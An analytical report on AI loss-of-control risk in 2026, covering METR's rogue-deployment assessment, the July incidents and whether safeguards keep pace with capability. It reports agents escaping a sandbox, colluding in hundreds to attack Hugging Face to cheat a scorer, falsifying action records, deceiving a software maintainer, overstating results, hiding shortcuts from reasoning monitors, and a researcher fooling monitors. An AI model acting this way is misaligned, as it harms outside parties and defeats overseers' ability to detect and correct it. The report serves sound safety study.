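METR based its assessment of motive mainly on incidents, including some that companies had reported to it privately, and gave little weight to staged demonstrations of misbehaviour. Agents facing hard tasks routinely deceived people or exceeded their instructions to finish the task or appear to have finished it. But METR knew of no case outside artificial scenarios in which an agent had taken an egregious action to gain long-term power. This matters because an agent that cheats to finish its current task has little reason to keep a rogue deployment going afterwards.

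One of METR's researchers tested the opportunity for evasion by spending weeks inside Anthropic playing the part of a misbehaving model. The researcher disabled or fooled the company's monitors with modest effort, but was able to plan in private. METR judged that the monitors would have caught the attempt almost immediately if they had also read the researcher's notes. Current models have to write out their reasoning to solve hard problems, so monitors can read something like those notes. METR therefore thought current models would find it very hard to do what the researcher did.

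METR concluded that agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments. They could not have hidden a large deployment from an active investigation, or kept it running against a high-priority effort to shut it down. This conclusion is about what agents could have done, not whether any had done it.

METR's arrangement with the companies limits how far outsiders can rely on its account. A company could redact its private information, or withdraw without announcement before approving the release of that information. METR admits that it left out some unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant. The omissions probably make the published account milder than the private one. Still, the companies had no right to approve the conclusions, and nobody else has had comparable access to four competing developers at once.

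The Singapore Consensus, a July 2026 research agenda with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, also judged that current abilities were insufficient for loss of control (Bengio, Kankanhalli et al., 2026). It cites the *International AI Safety Report* for this, so the two findings are not independent. It describes newer experiments on replication and resistance to shutdown as early evidence about component abilities. METR's conclusion is compatible with this judgment, because a company that can shut down a small rogue deployment has not lost control in the strict sense.

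### The incidents of July 2026

That month OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack, so it had removed the guardrails that normally limit hacking. It ran the agents in an environment without internet access, but they got out and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and test materials. According to OpenAI's first account, reported by Kahn and Forlini (2026) in *OpenAI says its AI models secretly broke out*, the agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's strongest public model at the time, and on a stronger unreleased model. OpenAI said the models had gone to extreme lengths to obtain the test's answers.

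METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, then investigated independently and published their findings in late August. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents separate, but about 1,200 of them had communicated without permission, and about 700 joined the attack. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in less than a week. Most of the attackers were looking for information about the automatic scorer so that their cheating would pass, since the agents had already found a way to produce answers. Some gave up their own chance of finishing a task to help the others. Some also falsified parts of the record of their actions.

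Hugging Face itself discovered and contained the attack, and announced it on July 16. OpenAI, which was responsible for the agents, did not notice suspicious activity until July 19. The incident is therefore evidence about OpenAI's safeguards as well as the agents' abilities.

A second incident followed within a week. AISI had run a hacking exercise 122 times across seven models. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes 10 runs in which an agent took unauthorised action against real people or organisations. In the most serious case, an agent tried to deceive the maintainer of a public software project into accepting malicious code, but the maintainer refused. AISI's security staff noticed unusual traffic on July 28, three days after the behaviour began, and contained it within about an hour.

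AISI counted 19 such actions, most of them part of one sustained effort. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in 9 of its 43 runs. GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, both in one of its 35 runs. No agent escaped from its test environment, since AISI had deliberately allowed internet access and switched off the developers' filters. AISI found no resulting harm, but observed that in several cases harm was narrowly avoided and that this depended on a person's vigilance.

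Anthropic and Meta had also separately reported that agents had left their test environments, according to Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026). In May, OpenAI agents took over an old German-language wiki and used it to collaborate on their tasks. Moody (2026) writes in *AI Agents Are Not Going "Rogue"* that OpenAI seems to have known about this for months before it became public in September. If so, the public record of such incidents is incomplete and delayed.

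### Was the attack halfway to a takeover?

Ajeya Cotra of METR, one of the investigators, wrote that the attack felt more than halfway to a full AI takeover compared with the cheating that researchers knew of six months earlier. The earlier cases typically involved a single agent that altered a test or read an answer file. In the July attack, hundreds of agents cooperated for days on projects that outlasted any one of them. Cotra argued that another jump of this size in scale, cooperation, ambition and deceptiveness could lead agents to try very hard to maintain a hidden rogue deployment inside an AI company.

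Cotra also expected frontier agents to be able to establish such a deployment within six months, or by about the end of February 2027. This forecast covers only the first step towards a takeover, though some readers took it to mean a takeover by that date. In the later steps, the agents would weaken the systems meant to detect them and recruit newer, more capable models. Meanwhile, the company would hand more of its work to the agents, until they controlled how it built the next models. By then, governments and armed forces might depend on the same AI systems.

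One objection is that the test conditions encouraged the behaviour. Cotra explained on the Dwarkesh Podcast's *Inside the OpenAI agent swarm that hacked Hugging Face* that roughly 30–40% of the test's tasks were unintentionally impossible, and that the agents had learned in training to persist even when a task looked impossible. The vast majority of the agents that communicated probably had such tasks. This makes the incident weaker evidence of how inclined agents are to evade control, but it doesn't change what they showed they could do. AISI's incident suggests that impossible tasks are only part of the explanation. Mistakes in AISI's instructions made some runs look unsolvable within the rules, but in other runs an agent overstepped even though it had the instructions it needed.

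Another objection is that the safeguards were poor. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues make the general point that existing methods could have prevented many recent AI incidents, and AISI concedes that it had no monitoring designed to watch its exercise in real time. The poor safeguards are a good reason to doubt that July's agents could defeat a well-run system. But the safeguards that failed in July belonged to a leading developer and a government institute.

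"Halfway" is also hard to interpret, because nobody has measured the distance. The agents showed that they could organise and attack, but not that they could survive a company hunting for them, spread into newer models or get people to hand over more authority. Hugging Face contained them without OpenAI's help. Cotra replies that they were trying to fool an automatic scorer and made little effort to hide from people, though they could easily have done so. This is fair, but their ability to hide from people remains untested. In METR's spring assessment, stealth was one of the things agents did badly.

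Moody objects to the word "rogue" as an anthropomorphism that makes good headlines but obscures the real issues. On the podcast, the interviewer made the same objection to describing agents as if they were comrades making sacrifices. The objection is a useful warning against assuming that the agents felt loyalty or fear. It does less to weaken the finding that 700 agents attacked a company, which would be just as serious if they had no inner life.

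The six-month forecast is therefore easier to defend than the claim about takeover. In the spring, METR had already judged small rogue deployments plausible, and Cotra further predicted that agents would be able to keep one hidden. By September, METR's president was testifying to a US Senate subcommittee about the attack and patterns across the industry (*Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents*).

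### Models the public cannot test

METR tentatively planned to repeat its assessment in late 2026, but had not published a second edition as of early December. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), a narrower study METR published in October, examined one part of Anthropic's own account of its risks. It relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of that document, and Anthropic could have vetoed the review, though it redacted nothing.

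METR had much better access for its November *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. It agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from the models of July 15 were low, but thought those models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Later that month, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities most useful for AI research were also becoming harder to measure. None of this work includes a new assessment of whether agents at several companies could start a rogue deployment and keep it going.

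Some of the most capable models never reach the public. In August Anthropic disclosed an unreleased "Model 2" that was noticeably better than its public models at many internal tasks. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that staff were using it heavily for programming, agentic work and data generation, and that the company had no plans to release it. A model used this way has a great deal of access.

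Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, reported on November 24 that both companies had models far more powerful than their public ones, and that these had been hard to contain or control in internal tests. According to more than two dozen sources, many employees no longer believed the strongest models could be released safely. Some thought the problem could be fixed, others that training should stop. Anthropic responded that keeping a model inside the company does not make it safe. This is true of a model that helps write the company's code.

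These accounts are weak as a measurement. The sources are anonymous, worried employees may be more willing than others to talk to a reporter, and the article gives no test designs or success rates. "Hard to control" could describe a model that ignores instructions or one that repeatedly gets out of its test environment, and these would call for very different responses. But the more than two dozen sources work with systems that outsiders cannot examine. Their accounts are a good reason to doubt that tests of public models show the limit of what AI systems can now do.

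### Nineteen studies and a cautious rating

In October 2026, a review of 19 recent studies reached a much milder conclusion, rating the evidence for loss of control as a whole "weakly plausible". The review, *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026), covered eight properties that could contribute to loss of control, such as strategic deception, self-preservation and autonomous replication.

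The rating depends on three kinds of validity. Suppose researchers place a model in an invented office and it disables an invented monitor. Construct validity means that the test measures the intended property, but the model might be imitating a story it has read. Content validity means that the test covers enough cases, and one kind of monitor may be too few. External validity means that the model would do the same in a real office. Three of the reviewers scored each study separately and settled disagreements by majority vote. A study with an insufficient score on any kind of validity counted as "speculative", however striking its result. A study that mostly warranted caution could reach only "weakly plausible" or "weakly implausible", depending on what it found.

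No study scored highly on external validity. Strategic deception had the broadest support, with seven assessments, but was rated only weakly plausible. The evidence on autonomous replication was speculative because the two available studies conflicted. Situational awareness was rated weakly implausible, even though Bengio and colleagues had written in February that models now regularly identify test prompts as tests. Uuk and colleagues gave the most weight to a study that found evidence against situational awareness, and objected that the supporting studies could not distinguish self-knowledge from memorised text. They note that more generous scoring could change the rating to weakly plausible.

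"Weakly plausible" describes the quality and direction of the evidence and does not mean that loss of control is unlikely. The rating is low mostly because the tests were flawed, not because models behaved well in them. Uuk and colleagues point out that striking results attract attention and were probably over-represented among the studies they chose. That bias would have pushed ratings up, yet no property received a strong one. The review fairly criticizes research that people often cite with too much confidence, but it covers only models available up to mid-2025, before any of the models involved in the July incidents.

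### Why the assessments differ

Much of the disagreement comes from asking different questions. Bengio and colleagues asked whether systems could cause a loss of control from which recovery would be impossible or extremely difficult. METR asked whether agents could start something that a company might still be able to stop. Uuk and colleagues asked how good the published evidence was. Their respective answers, "not yet", "plausibly" and "weak", can all be right about the same model. Cotra made a forecast about the agents of February 2027, which even a perfect description of the agents of July 2026 could not confirm or refute.

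The review by Uuk and colleagues stops in mid-2025. If the length of task that agents can complete kept doubling every seven months, it grew about fivefold between then and the Axios report of November 2026. The gap is wider for researchers without access to companies' internal models. In February Bengio and colleagues wrote, based on published research, that agents could not yet work on their own for long periods. The same month, METR began testing internal models and found that they could complete projects that would take an expert days or weeks. Part of the difference is due to the kind of task, because METR's finding applies where progress is easy to check, and progress at hiding from people rarely is. But a reader who had only the published research would have underestimated the agents that companies were already using internally.

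The hardest disagreement to resolve is over what counts as good evidence. Uuk and colleagues observe that for the most dangerous abilities, responsible researchers may never be able to run a realistic experiment. Nobody should release a system onto the internet to find out whether it can spread, for example. The July attack had the realism that the 19 studies lacked, since the network and the victim were real. But nobody chose its conditions to answer a question, it had no comparison group, and agents had falsified entries in about 7% of the records the investigators examined. Someone who insists on controlled studies will therefore find the case for concern weak, while someone who counts incidents will find it strong, and more studies of artificial scenarios are unlikely to settle the disagreement.

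METR's spring assessment is the most useful of these for judging whether there is still time to limit the capacity by design, because it considered the companies' own models together with the safeguards those models would have to defeat. Its finding that agents could start a rogue deployment looks, if anything, too cautious after the July incidents. It also concluded that a company could still find and shut down such a deployment once it looked for one, but there has been no comparable test since March, and METR expected this ability to weaken within months.

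## Are safeguards keeping pace?

Whether companies can still find and shut down a rogue deployment depends on how fast agents are gaining abilities and how fast people are improving safeguards. Researchers can measure some of the abilities fairly well, but they have hardly any measurements of safeguards over time. Most claims about which is ahead therefore compare a measured trend in abilities with an impression of how safeguards are improving.

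### A lead that runs out

Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, describe the race as a gap between two quantities that change over time:

G(t) = C_AI(t) − C_control(t)

C_AI is the ability of AI systems to do things with serious consequences. C_control is the combined ability of developers, governments and technical systems to understand, monitor, restrict and interrupt what AI systems do. The gap between them grows whenever C_AI rises faster than C_control.

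The gap between AI capability and safeguards can't be calculated by subtraction because the two have no common unit. Researchers measure capability by test scores or the length of the tasks an agent can finish. They measure safeguards, if at all, by how often a monitor catches bad behaviour or how quickly staff respond to an alert. Nobody knows how many percentage points of detection make up for an extra hour of task length. Even capability alone lacks a proper scale, according to the forum post *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*. Unlike a degree Celsius, which is the same amount of warming at any temperature, a point on an AI test may represent a small improvement at one level and an enormous one at another.

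One way to compare safeguards with capability is to rate safeguards by the most capable system they could contain. Suppose today's safeguards could contain a system eight times as capable as today's best, a lead of three doublings. If capability doubles every four months and safeguards every eight, the lead shrinks by an eighth of a doubling each month (1/4 − 1/8) and is gone in 24 months. If capability instead doubles every two months and safeguards still double every eight, the lead shrinks by three-eighths of a doubling each month and is gone in 8 months.

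The slower case looks like this, with today's capability set at 1:

| Months from now | Capability | Safeguards | Safeguards ÷ capability | Safeguards − capability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 8 | 8 | 7 |
| 8 | 4 | 16 | 4 | 12 |
| 16 | 16 | 32 | 2 | 16 |
| 24 | 64 | 64 | 1 | 0 |

The ratio falls throughout, but the difference rises for 16 months, then falls to zero over the next eight. Someone tracking only the difference would think the safeguards were pulling ahead during those first 16 months. The choice of measure can therefore reverse the apparent trend, even when everyone agrees on the underlying numbers.

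Extending the lead also adds less time when capability grows faster. A fourth doubling would add eight months in the slower case and less than three in the faster one. A pause in capability growth would stop the lead from shrinking while the pause lasted.

Nobody knows how far safeguards are ahead of AI capabilities, because testing whether safeguards could contain a system eight times as capable as today's would require having that system. Sienicki and Sienicki also warn that the direction of the gap between capabilities and safeguards doesn't show whether safeguards are adequate, since they may still be adequate while the gap widens, and a constant gap may already be unsafe.

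### The length of tasks

The best-known measure of capability growth is METR's time horizon. METR gives human experts and AI agents the same tasks, mostly in software, and records how long the humans take. An agent's 50% time horizon is the task length at which METR predicts it will succeed half the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that this length reflects a task's difficulty, not how long an agent can work unsupervised. OpenAI's GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. Of the tasks that took people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it always completed about a third, always failed another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

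By May 2026 the best models had exceeded the test's range, and METR warned that values above 16 hours were unreliable. In November Kinniment and colleagues published an update with much longer tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of tasks models can finish now doubles every 3.6 months. At that rate, task length would grow tenfold in a year, compared with about threefold at the seven-month doubling time that Bengio and colleagues cited in February.

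Kinniment and colleagues found much weaker results where success depends on judgement. They asked models to design new tests of AI systems, and METR's staff found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on real tasks from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, and none met the group's standard for an employee. Even in programming, an automatic check can overstate success. METR's *Notes* include a finding that the people who maintain software projects would reject about half of recent agents' changes that had passed a standard test.

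Time horizons are therefore a good guide to how fast agents are improving at work that a computer can grade, but may overstate how fast agents are getting better at hiding from an investigator.

### The fall in pretraining loss

Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen. The loss is low when the model gives a high probability to the word that comes next. In November 2026, OpenAI published this figure for 13 of its models, measured on a sample of its own code that it had kept out of training.

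The METR analysis *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) fitted two straight lines to the loss data. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026, and has since fallen by about 0.156 a year, 7.1 times as fast. If OpenAI used natural logarithms, as is usual, the typical probability its models gave to the correct next piece of text used to rise by about 2% a year and now rises by about 17% a year.

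Capability has not necessarily grown seven times as fast, because loss leaves out everything a model gains from reinforcement learning. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) gives the example of GPT-4o and o3, which had roughly the same loss but scored 127 and 149 on an index of capability. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) notes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 also had similar losses, although OpenAI released them almost three years apart. OpenAI's progress in those years came mostly from later stages of training, so the earlier slope was unusually shallow, which makes the ratio of seven look more dramatic.

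The steep part of the curve may also be temporary. In *gw's Shortform*, on the forum LessWrong, gw (2026) argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years of ordinary human research at once. If so, the fall in loss should slow down when that backlog runs out. This explanation fits the dates well, though gw offers it only as a default until a better one appears. Mowshowitz mentions that the philosopher Toby Ord raises another doubt, that the bend in the curve may be an artefact of measurement. Mowshowitz thinks this unlikely, but OpenAI acknowledges that its sample of code was small.

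Broader capability indexes show no matching sudden change. In a December 5 note, METR suggested that this discrepancy could arise because models differ in how much they gain from writing longer answers. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) describes this as a hypothesis that METR reviewed less thoroughly than its main research. Kaplan's *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), published on December 4, includes Anthropic's own loss curve, which also falls over time. Loss curves from more companies would help show whether the sudden change was peculiar to OpenAI.

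### Is AI speeding up AI research?

The doubling times in the toy case stay fixed, but AI systems that help build their successors could shorten them. If capability doubled every four months for a year and every two months after that, the lead of three doublings would last 16 months instead of 24.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) provides the most detailed evidence. METR staff spent eleven weeks working at Anthropic, studying internal data and interviewing about 15 employees. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They based the public estimate on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many tests into one score. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models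 About Twice as Fast* (2026) puts the speed-up at a factor of about 1.9, and the 95% confidence interval runs from 1.5 up to 2.8.

That interval understates the uncertainty. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that other reasonable ways of analysing the same tests gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and that including other companies' models lowered the estimate to 1.4. METR was confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain the change. It tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI, but thought other causes had mattered more in late 2025. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could help competitors, so outsiders cannot check the reasoning behind the 80% figure.

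Anthropic had been more cautious in its public risk report in August, which described AI as speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) says that the private version put the central estimate just below two and said the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the indicators in that version.

Doubling overall progress would require speeding up the researchers themselves by much more. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, sets out the reasoning:

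1. Models improve through more computing power and through better methods. If computing power grows no faster than before, better methods have to arrive two to three times as fast to double the total.
2. Finding better methods takes both researchers' work and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, the work has to speed up by the square of that figure, or about four to nine times.
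3. Researchers make the easy discoveries first, so keeping up the new pace takes more and more work. Cotra therefore guesses that the speed-up is now about tenfold.

Anthropic's staff informally report a speed-up of about twelvefold, which is consistent with this result. But the result depends heavily on the starting figure for overall progress. If overall progress were only 1.4 times as fast, the first two steps of the calculation would give a speed-up of about two to three times.

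Anthropic may just have got the same gain from reinforcement learning as OpenAI, but later. The pseudonymous LessWrong writer nostalgebraist offers this simpler explanation for Anthropic's acceleration in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a collection of posts begun in 2024. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found that growth in the best score on its index nearly doubled in April 2024, at roughly the time companies began to use reinforcement learning to train models to reason at length. nostalgebraist points out that this was mainly an acceleration at OpenAI. Anthropic's models sped up by a similar amount in late 2025, so each company's pace doubled once. METR partly agrees, since it also thinks that causes other than AI contributed at first. The dispute is about why the faster pace has lasted, and the redacted evidence matters most for that question.

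Google DeepMind has given two different accounts of how much AI is speeding up its research. In October, the company said it saw no significant speed-up, although AI wrote most of its production code, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*. Its internal index of capability had risen at a steady rate, and people still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. It attributed the unusually high score of its Gemini 4 Argon model to more computing power and investment. But in an interview that The News International covered on November 29, the company's Koray Kavukcuoglu said AI's help in building its successors was a major factor in recent gains. Both accounts could be true if AI's contribution grew quickly that autumn. They may also use different standards, since AI can contribute a great deal to progress that is no faster than before.

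Epoch AI tested the ability more directly in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026). It asked two models to invent a training method as good as one that human researchers had recently found and the models had not seen. After experiments costing thousands of dollars, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Both wrote reports that overstated their results. Two newer models did better without fully solving the task, but they already knew of the method. The results are strong evidence that the first two models could not replace inventive researchers. They are weaker evidence of how much those models speed up a researcher who supplies the ideas and has them write code and run experiments.

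Forecasters have mostly moved towards earlier dates. The AI Futures Project, which wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, predicted in its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* of November 10 that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would probably arrive in 2027 unless people deliberately slowed development substantially. Before the update, even the author with the earliest forecast gave only even odds of this happening before 2029. The update also puts the chance of AI beating top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028 at between 35% and 65%. Its main evidence is an estimate that AI is already speeding up research at one company, so the forecast does not independently support that estimate. However, forecasters had recently underestimated how much AI would speed up research. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, recalls that METR's team had not expected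 substantial acceleration, and that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year.

### How weaker overseers cope with stronger systems

Safeguards have no equivalent of the time horizon. The closest thing is research on scalable oversight, in which people use weaker, trusted AI systems to supervise stronger ones. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels et al., 2025) models this as a game between an overseer and a more capable opponent. It uses Elo ratings, a system from chess in which the difference between two players' ratings predicts how often each will win. An overseer rated equal to its opponent wins half the time, one rated 200 points lower wins about 24% of the time, and one rated 400 points lower about 9%.

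Engels and colleagues give each player one rating for general ability and another for the oversight game being played. Over a middle range, the game rating rises in a straight line with general ability. Below that range, the player is too weak to play the game, so a little more ability doesn't help. Above it, the player has mastered the game and cannot improve. The researchers first checked this model on a version of the simple game Nim, then applied it to Mafia (a party game about finding hidden culprits), a debate, a search for malicious code and a war game. It approximately described performance in all four.

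The effect of a gap in general ability depends on how much each point of general ability adds to a player's score in the oversight game. If it adds a full point, an overseer 400 points behind in general ability wins 9% of the time. If it adds half a point, the same overseer is only 200 points behind in the game and wins 24% of the time. Developers could therefore improve oversight without a stronger overseer by designing checks that depend less on matching the system's ability.

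Engels and colleagues also studied doing oversight in stages. A trusted model checks a somewhat stronger one, which then becomes the trusted model for the next step. Suppose the final system is 800 points above the first overseer, and the rules give overseers an advantage worth 400 points. These figures are invented, and the example leaves out the flat parts of the curve:

| Steps | Gap at each step | Chance that every step succeeds |
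|---|---|---|
| 1 | 800 points | 9% |
| 2 | 400 points | 25% |
| 4 | 200 points | 33% |
| 8 | 100 points | 27% |

Each step is safer when it is smaller, but every extra step adds another chance to fail, so there is a best number of steps. Without the built-in advantage, adding steps would not help.

Games have fixed rules and a clear winner, but a company may never learn that its monitor missed something. METR has tested monitors in a more realistic setting by giving agents a hidden second task alongside an ordinary one and having another model review their actions. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) shows how detection accuracy varied with the relative strength of the agent and the monitor. An earlier experiment described in METR's *Notes* found that strength was not the only factor. Harder hidden tasks were easier to detect, and small models could learn to evade larger monitors.

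### Reasoning that people can read

Models' written reasoning works as a safeguard because a monitor can read it, although developers did not design it for that purpose. Suppose a programmer asks an agent to repair a program until it passes a set of tests. The agent writes that it could copy the expected answers into the program, then does so. The program passes every test, so the written reasoning may be the easiest place to notice the cheating.

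Training can destroy this safeguard. If a developer penalises the agent for writing about the shortcut, the training algorithm rewards the agent equally for no longer taking the shortcut and for taking it without mentioning it.

During one training run, Google accidentally applied a penalty meant for taking shortcuts to the model's written reasoning as well, according to *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (October 2026). Shortcuts that the model openly discussed fell by 61%, which would have looked like a great improvement to anyone reading only the reasoning. But the share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Google uses the case to explain why it does not penalise its models' written reasoning.

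Google was trying to avoid this accident when it happened, and it found and published the error. Other companies may be less careful, and a similar error could be hard to notice because its main symptom is reasoning that looks better.

Less direct training can also have an effect. METR fine-tuned four models on small sets of examples in which a model followed instructions about how to write its reasoning. METR's *Notes* report that the average rate at which the models followed such instructions on unfamiliar tasks then rose from 2.9% to 8.8%. The low starting rate is reassuring, because a model that can't control its written reasoning can't easily keep incriminating thoughts out of it. Even 8.8% is low, but a little training tripled the rate, and companies routinely train models to follow instructions.

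### Looking inside the model

Interpretability could provide a safeguard that doesn't depend on what a model writes. Researchers in this field study the numbers a network produces while it works and try to find out what they represent. If they fully succeeded, a monitor could detect a shortcut or a plan to deceive that the model never mentioned.

In December 2026, Anthropic's interpretability team stopped making a full explanation of neural networks its main aim and turned to safety work that could bring benefits within 18 months. Jack Lindsey described the change in a priorities update that also raised doubts about how well alignment training generalises. A complete account of how a model works had proved difficult, but translating a model's internal activity into ordinary text was going better. Anthropic already uses tools that do this as the basis of monitors for models in production,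 though the team does not consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

The change helps in the near term, since a tool that catches some deception next year is more useful to a company's security staff than a full theory that arrives too late. But it also limits how much such tools can achieve. A partial translation may leave out exactly what a monitor is meant to detect, and a developer who trained a model against that monitor might make it less useful, as Google's penalty did with written reasoning.

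### Safeguards that nobody switched on

*We can't trust them completely* (Gioino, 2026) reports a briefing in which Alan Chan and Sam Manning of the think tank GovAI warned that AI companies often run their newest models internally before deploying safeguards for them. Anthropic acknowledged that when its Claude models broke into three companies during tests, they were running without the monitoring it uses on public versions. Chan also said the AI tools that investigators used to review the agents' records after the Hugging Face attack were "super, super unreliable".

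A smooth curve that doubles every eight months leaves out sudden changes in control. Control could improve suddenly without any research if a company switched on an existing monitor, which is much quicker than inventing a new one. It could also fall overnight if a company disabled a monitor to run a test.

### What can be compared

The data can show whether AI capability is growing faster than it used to, as long as the measure stays the same, but the answer depends on which measure is used. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* examined four measures and found that progress on three sped up at about the time reasoning models appeared. Progress on the fourth, a set of unusual programming problems, did not change pace, perhaps because the test allowed only five attempts and no outside tools. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* adds that agreement between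 measures may be weaker evidence than it seems, because a shared flaw could make them all appear to speed up at the same time.

Researchers can also test a particular agent against a particular monitor. If they repeated the test with each new generation, they could track how much weaker than the agent a monitor can be and still catch it. This would come close to measuring the lead in the toy case. METR's *November 2025 progress report* (2025) names scaling laws for automated monitors as a goal, but one-off experiments do not yet show a trend. Evaluation awareness, a model's ability to recognise that it is being tested, is a further obstacle. In a November 2026 study summarised in METR's *Notes*, recent models were increasingly able to tell 19 tests of alignment from 36 tests of ability, often because the setting looked fake. A monitor that catches an agent in such a test may do worse when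 the agent has no reason to suspect it is being tested.

Anthropic's interpretability team is choosing work that could produce results by about the middle of 2028, while the AI Futures Project expects AI to be able to replace the best AI researchers in 2027. If both dates hold, some of the new safeguards would arrive after the systems that most need them. But mid-2028 is the latest date in the team's 18-month window, and some of its tools are already in use. The forecast is also uncertain because it relies heavily on one company's acceleration, which may be anywhere from slight to nearly threefold.

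## Why might safeguards arrive in time?

People who expect safeguards to arrive in time mostly argue that developers will get enough chances to correct their mistakes, not that safeguards improve faster than capability. They expect capability to grow gradually, so that each system is only a little more capable than the last. They also expect weak systems to fail visibly before strong ones can hide their failures, and developers and governments to respond. For a while, they argue, AI will be strong enough to help with safety research but too weak to escape control. Some optimists add that institutions can withhold power from a system however intelligent it is, and that engineers have often made dangerous machines safe while developing them. All of these claims face serious objections, but the overall case could hold even if some of them are wrong.

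### Capability grows gradually

*Takeoff speeds* (Christiano, 2018) gives the best-known argument for gradual growth. It argues that somebody will build a slightly worse version of a world-changing AI system first, because a slightly worse version of something is easier to build than the thing itself. That version would make the economy grow almost as fast, and armed forces almost as strong, as the full version would. The full version would therefore arrive in a world that had some practice with a system nearly as powerful.

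Christiano also put the prediction in a testable form, that world output will double over some four-year period before it first doubles in a single year. A four-year doubling means growth of about 19% a year, and the world economy now grows by about 3%, so the test has not begun. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who expects a much sharper break at around human-level ability, went through Christiano's essay line by line in a 2021 exchange with him. Nothing since then has settled which of them is right about that stage.

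A more troublesome objection is that even gradual growth can be fast. Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds* compares it to Mount Everest, where every point is barely higher than the point a millimetre away, but nobody would want to ski down. The researcher Tom Davidson estimated that AI would take about three years to go from being able to do 20% of human jobs, weighted by economic value, to all of them, and that significantly superhuman systems would follow within another year.

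Control depends on how much capability changes while people respond to a failure. OpenAI staff first saw agents reaching the internet without permission in late May 2026, and the company announced its main changes on August 26. If the length of task that agents can complete doubles every 3.6 months, as METR found, it grew by a factor of about 1.8 in those three months. At that rate, a government that took a year to respond would face agents that could complete tasks ten times as long.

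Christiano now seems worried about the speed too. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI #195*, writes that superintelligent AI researchers might arrive within a year if trends continue, and that Christiano went on the Dwarkesh Podcast to warn about this. Fast but gradual growth is still better than a sudden jump, because a safeguard that works on one system will probably have some effect on a slightly stronger one. *How do takeoff speeds affect the probability of bad outcomes* concludes that slow growth is more likely to end well but is not safer in every way, because AI would transform the economy and society before the greatest danger arrived. Governments might then have to deal with that danger during several other crises.

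### Weaker systems fail visibly first

Gradual growth gives people a warning only if they notice the failures. The computer scientists Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) argue in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents* that this year's incidents fit the optimistic pattern, because the agents' behaviour became widely known while they were still far from causing serious harm and were bad at hiding what they had done. During the attack on Hugging Face, one agent wrote in its reasoning that its actions were "arguably unauthorized".

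But a list of known failures can't show that hidden ones are rare. Several of this year's incidents came to light late, or only because people went looking. According to 80,000 Hours' *'Warning shots' for AI*, Anthropic found three intrusions by its models after reviewing 141,006 test runs, and OpenAI confirmed in September that its agents had attacked another software service two months before they attacked Hugging Face. Since the public can take months to learn about agents that are bad at hiding, more skilled ones may never be discovered.

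Optimists can reply that companies were making little effort to monitor their models. OpenAI had monitors that read its models' reasoning, but did not run them on the tests that led to the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI estimates in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents broke in.

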